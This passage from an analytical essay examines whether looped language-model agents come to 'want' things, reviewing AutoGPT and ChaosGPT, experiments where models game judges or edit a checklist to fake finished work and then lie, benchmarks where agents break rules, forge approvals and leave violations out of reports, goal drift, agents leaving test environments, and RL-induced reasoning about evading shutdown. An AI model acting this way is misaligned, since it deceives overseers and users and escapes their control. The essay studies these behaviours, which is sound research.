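He also claimed that the target the system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one its user asked for, though he said he was giving even less argument for this. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system that had become very good at getting round obstacles, and had the wrong target, would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

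Christiano agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but he rejected the tight link between wanting things and doing long tasks. If a system can say equally well which action would produce the most of *X* and which would produce the most of *Y*, it is good at working out consequences, and the person writing the prompt supplies the aim. Looped language models could already get round some obstacles in 2023, so by Soares's definition they already wanted things. Christiano argued that the case for danger depends on wants that people can't change by changing the prompt.

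Christiano instead thought that a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that correlated with reward during training. On this view, the danger comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the length of the task.

Another critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, without goals that persist from one situation to another. He expected most agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise and try again, rather than from the model itself. He admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and a commenter replied that this was almost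 the whole disagreement.

A defender of Soares pointed out that a want people can read and control is still a want, and that whether wants will stay controllable is a separate question. This seems right, but it means that showing a system has wants does little to show that it is dangerous. If "wanting" only means sticking to a target through a task, then any agent that can finish long tasks wants things, including one that drops the target as soon as the user asks. Premise 6 also depends on the claim that systems will pursue targets nobody chose.

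### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

By the time of this exchange, hobbyists had tried the loop in public. In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran on models such as GPT-4. The user gave it a role and a few goals. The model then wrote its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search or a change to a file. The program ran the command and put the result into the next prompt. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, worked through a list of tasks. One call to the model did the task at the top of the list, another used the result to write new tasks, and a third put the list in order.

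ChaosGPT was an instance of AutoGPT that an anonymous user told to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The user let it run without approving each step. It searched for powerful weapons, made notes on the largest nuclear bomb ever tested and posted threats on Twitter. It also tried to recruit a second language model, which refused to help.

These programs mostly stalled, even on harmless work. They repeated searches, kept splitting tasks into smaller ones, lost earlier results and often couldn't determine whether they had finished. The models made mistakes too often for a long chain of steps to succeed, and the scaffolds couldn't reliably catch those mistakes.

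Sceptics concluded from this that putting a model in a loop did not produce a driven agent, since the programs lost track of their tasks and the only sinister goals were those users had typed in. People who worried about AI risk concluded that somebody would always type in such goals, and that the programs had failed for lack of skill, which better models would fix. Soares's defender thought that wanting comes in degrees, and that a scaffold like AutoGPT's makes a model want things somewhat more.

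The worried side was right about skill, because programs of much the same design now carry out long tasks. But ChaosGPT is not evidence for premise 6. Although dominance and survival are standard examples of instrumental subgoals, ChaosGPT pursued them because the user had listed them as goals.

### Loops that game the score without retraining

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the weights fixed and change only the feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit college application essays. One copy of the model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggesting changes. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the judge scored the new version. The researchers repeated this for five rounds on 23 real essays, under four settings, with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4. Three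 human readers scored every version using the same rubric.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then climbed well above the readers'. In the last round, the readers thought the essays had become worse, while the judge's scores stayed high. Both sets of scores rose steadily only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone, without the history of edits, gave scores close to the readers', so the gap between the judge's scores and theirs wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 being a bad judge of essays. The gap appeared when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of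 one model, reading the same text, misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the readers' scores rose towards the end.

The writer followed the judge's suggestions and the judge scored what it saw, but together they moved towards essays that the judge overrated. The loop as a whole was optimizing for inflated scores, which nobody had asked for, though it would be odd to say that either copy wanted them. Similarly, the sepsis teams saved money in ways that were worse for patients without any agent preferring to.

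*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports more deliberate misconduct. In its main test, a model was given a checklist of unfinished research tasks and could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the work look done. After each failure, the program showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better and let it try again with its earlier attempts still in view.

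GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, which suggests a true rate below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten unconnected tries would succeed at most 0.3% of the time. With feedback and reflection between attempts, the model edited the checklist in 2% of series, so the feedback must have done more than give it extra chances. Other models went from just above 0% to as much as 97%, and the more capable ones found the trick sooner and more often. In one transcript, a model already trained on two easier tasks of this kind first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After one round of reflection, it planned to lie and then lied.

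This is some of the clearest evidence that a loop can produce conduct that the same weights almost never produce from a single prompt. The evidence has two large limits. First, cheating was the only way to succeed, so any process that improved the reward had to find it, whereas most real tasks can also be done honestly. Second, the transcripts don't always show a model set on deception. In many, its reasoning was less coherently deceptive, and in some it tried to do the unfinished work, although it had been told in the prompt that it was too late. On the most serious task, where the model could rewrite the code that calculated its reward, feedback alone never led to a success.

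Newer models still have this weakness. *COBALT* (2026) gave models that were writing programs feedback from faulty tests. The models could change their code but not the tests, and even the latest ones often changed the code to satisfy the wrong feedback. A loop can therefore lead a capable model away from what its user wanted without anybody giving it a new aim. The behavior may look more like gullibility than scheming, because a programmer who trusts the tests would do the same.

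A looped predictor can also save a trick and reuse it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own written instructions to win a judge's approval. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's job was to find defects, and it became no more precise at that. A person can read and delete such an instruction, unlike a behaviour stored in the weights, but its effects may not be obvious from its wording.

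### Agents told to keep going

In these experiments the loop rewarded the wrong thing, but an agent might also pursue the right thing too hard. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 open models into simulated workplaces, such as a payments company and a hospital system, and gave each a job that it couldn't finish without breaking a rule. For example, an agent had to pay a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The person who could sign was away, so the only proper course was to stop and report.

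Each job was run in two ways. In one, the run ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the agent was instructed to finish the job, and whenever it stopped early, the program sent it a message to keep going, up to six times. The rule was either in the user's request or in an internal document that the agent had to read.

| Jobs in which the agent broke the rule | Allowed to stop | Told to keep going |
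| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule in the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Among agents told to keep going, 98.3% of violations of a document's rule came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample that another model examined, 89% of the agents that broke such a rule had first written it down in their reasoning. One model submitted a return to a regulator without the finance chief's signature, after falsely recording that he had approved it by email. Another tried to sign under an employee's name.

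Lee and colleagues also tested the loop without the instruction to finish. Whenever the agent stopped, the program sent only a notice that the message was automatic and not from the user. For 23 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, this made no significant difference compared with letting the agent stop. Half of the extra violations under the full treatment also happened before the program had sent any reminder. The instruction therefore seems to have caused most of the extra violations, and restarting the agent added little by itself. However, the agents that could stop were already in an act-and-observe loop, so the test shows the effect of more looping but not the effect of looping itself.

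In the examined sample, 83% of the agents told to keep going cited the user's goal as their reason for breaking the rules. They were using bad means to pursue a goal that somebody had given them, and they gave that goal too much weight. This is dangerous, particularly because many left the violation out of their final reports or denied it, but it differs from the case that most worries Soares. The same models were far more obedient when the user stated the rule directly, which suggests a simple partial remedy.

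*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) reports a similar test with 40 scenarios in which agents had to meet a performance target. Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to meet the target and another that only pressured it to, which separates obedience from the agent's own choice. The 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints between 0.0% and 62.8% of the time, and most did so in at least a quarter of cases. Some later judged their own conduct unethical, which shows that a model can take an action to meet a target even when it can identify that action as unethical.

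### How hard models pursue the goals they have

An agent with hidden aims would presumably pursue something with determination. In 2025, models often lacked determination even about the goals in their prompts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal:

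goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random actions)

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well. Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 cm high, a model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and the model builds one 17 cm high. Its score is two thirds.

Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately to find out what a model could do. For example, they asked models to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, and then to build the tallest tower from several blocks, which required the same measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. A prompt urging the model to "really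 go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and they ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real trait. But the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that took too few measurements might have been following a habit of answering quickly, learned in training, which would be an end that the user hadn't given it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and worked without an elaborate scaffold.

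*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered surroundings with readings of the network's internal state to check whether an agent's actions fit what it appears to believe and plan. Behaviour alone is not enough evidence, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

*Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents keep their goals over time, partly to find early signs of an instrumental goal, such as making money, becoming permanent. All the agents tended to drift from their goals more on long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under pressure to change course. The study found evidence that they drifted partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the text, which is a different process from coming to value money for its own sake.

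More recent agents resist such pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize the profits of an imaginary hedge fund, and recent ones mostly kept to that goal. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. This fits the view that a looped model takes its goals from the text in its context. It also means an agent's own history can give it a goal that nobody chose. Even if later models drift less, they wouldn't necessarily be safer, since an agent that sticks to its goal may also be harder to correct.

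### Longer tasks

If Soares is right, agents that can do longer tasks should behave more as if they want things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

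*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and it found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. To finish a long task, a model must keep returning to the target after many errors and dead ends. This strongly supports Soares's claim in its behavioural sense. It also counts against the view that AutoGPT's failures proved looped language models could not keep working toward a goal.

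The same measurements don't show whether an agent keeps pursuing a target after the task ends, or whether its target ever differs from the one in the prompt. They don't settle the critic's prediction either, because an agent can pursue one job relentlessly and an unrelated job just as relentlessly an hour later. Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

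Agents usually broke more rules when told to keep going, but the choice of model made a much larger difference. In the simulated workplaces, the model with the highest rate broke 89.7% of the documents' rules when told to keep going, while GLM 5.3 broke 1.0%. All 12 models ran in the same scaffold with the same goals, so the difference must come mainly from the models.

### The problem of reinforcement learning

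In 2026, developers disclosed that some agents had left their test environments. Lee and colleagues cite one such incident in which the agents had been trained for persistence. Such training affects how to interpret nearly all of this evidence, because the argument concerns a model that only predicts, while developers also train almost all current agents by reinforcement learning. When such an agent cheats, the cause may be the loop or training that rewarded cheating.

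Both explanations are plausible. Reinforcement learning favours whatever habits lead to reward, including persistence and exploiting weak tests. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training, so the models that can do the longest tasks have probably had a lot of it. Soares would expect these models to be the most goal-directed because they can do long tasks, and Christiano would expect the same because they have earned so much reward, so watching the agents that companies sell can't show which of them is right.

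*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides direct evidence that training matters. It describes training models with rewards for misbehaviour, then giving them an agent's role in scenarios that offer a chance to do harm. Every model took harmful actions more often after training that rewarded it, under certain conditions, for answering requests it should refuse. The increase was slight after training that rewarded cheating on tasks. Neither kind of training made the models malicious in general. The researchers rewarded misconduct on purpose, so the results show what reinforcement learning can do but don't establish what ordinary training usually does.

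Even in the experiments that changed only the feedback, the models that wrote essays and those that edited the checklist had all gone through later training of some kind. One of the models in the checklist study, o1, had learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The feedback caused the change, but perhaps only in models that had already learned to respond to scores.

### An experiment that would separate the loop from the training

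A cleaner test would use a base model and a reward-trained model that are equally able to do the tasks. Researchers would ask each model once for a plan, then run each in the same loop, with the same tools and goals. They would count how often the plan or the actions included something that nobody had requested, such as obtaining extra passwords or making it harder to stop the program. These invented figures show how three possible causes would look:

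| Cause of the unrequested actions | Base model, asked once | Base model, in the loop | Reward-trained model, asked once | Reward-trained model, in the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loop | 1% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| Reward training | 1% | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Both together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

Real results like the top row would support the original argument, because a pure predictor would have become grasping as soon as it was put in a loop. Results like the middle row would favour Christiano's explanation. Results like the bottom row would mean that training creates a tendency that shows only when the model can act and see the effects of its actions.

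The researchers would also need to vary the task so that the extra passwords helped in one version and were useless in another. A model that collected them only when they helped would be pursuing an instrumental subgoal. Halfway through some runs, the user would replace the goal with one for which passwords were useless. If the model kept collecting them, the subgoal would have become an end in itself, as Soares's further claim would lead us to expect.

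Matching the two models' abilities would be difficult because reward training makes a model better at tasks, so the trained model would get further and have more chances to misbehave. The researchers could use a larger base model, or compare the models only on tasks that both complete equally often. Letting the base model draft several actions and keeping the best wouldn't work, because that would add selection to only one side of the comparison.

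A base model also needs examples in its prompt before it will use tools in the right format, and the examples suggest what sort of character is acting. Researchers should therefore give both models the same examples, then repeat the test with different ones. Even a base model starts with some tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text about AIs in a model's training data affects its scores on alignment tests. The training data of recent base models probably also includes many transcripts of earlier chatbots and agents, so a base model that sought power when run in a loop might be copying them.

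Published experiments have tried parts of this design. McKee-Reid and colleagues compared single attempts with a loop but used only models with later training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training but did not run it in a loop. They gave saved versions of the model the same 76 prompts inviting answers about evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of itself, hiding misconduct, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another model judged whether each answer showed that kind of reasoning.

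| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| After training on example responses | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

A larger version of the model also ended lower, at 22.4% after starting at 35.5%. This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always increases interest in power, although stopping the study at step 200 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

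There are other reasons to treat the results with caution. With only 76 prompts, one answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% near the peak. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have hidden some of the later reasoning if the model had learned to think for longer. This type of training rewards answers that a program can check, in subjects such as mathematics, where money and access usually don't help. Training on long computer tasks might have a different effect, because getting an extra password is sometimes the quickest way to finish them.

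Alparslan and colleagues started with a model already trained on example responses, and they counted what it wrote rather than what it did. None of these studies ran a base model and an equally capable reward-trained model in the same loop.

The answer might change little for companies that sell agents, since their products already combine the loop with reinforcement learning. It matters much more for proposals such as Scientist AI, which would put a predictor without that training inside a scaffold. If a base model in a loop sought access that nobody had asked for, designers of such systems could not rely on avoiding reinforcement learning to keep them safe. If only the reward-trained model did so, their approach would have good experimental support.
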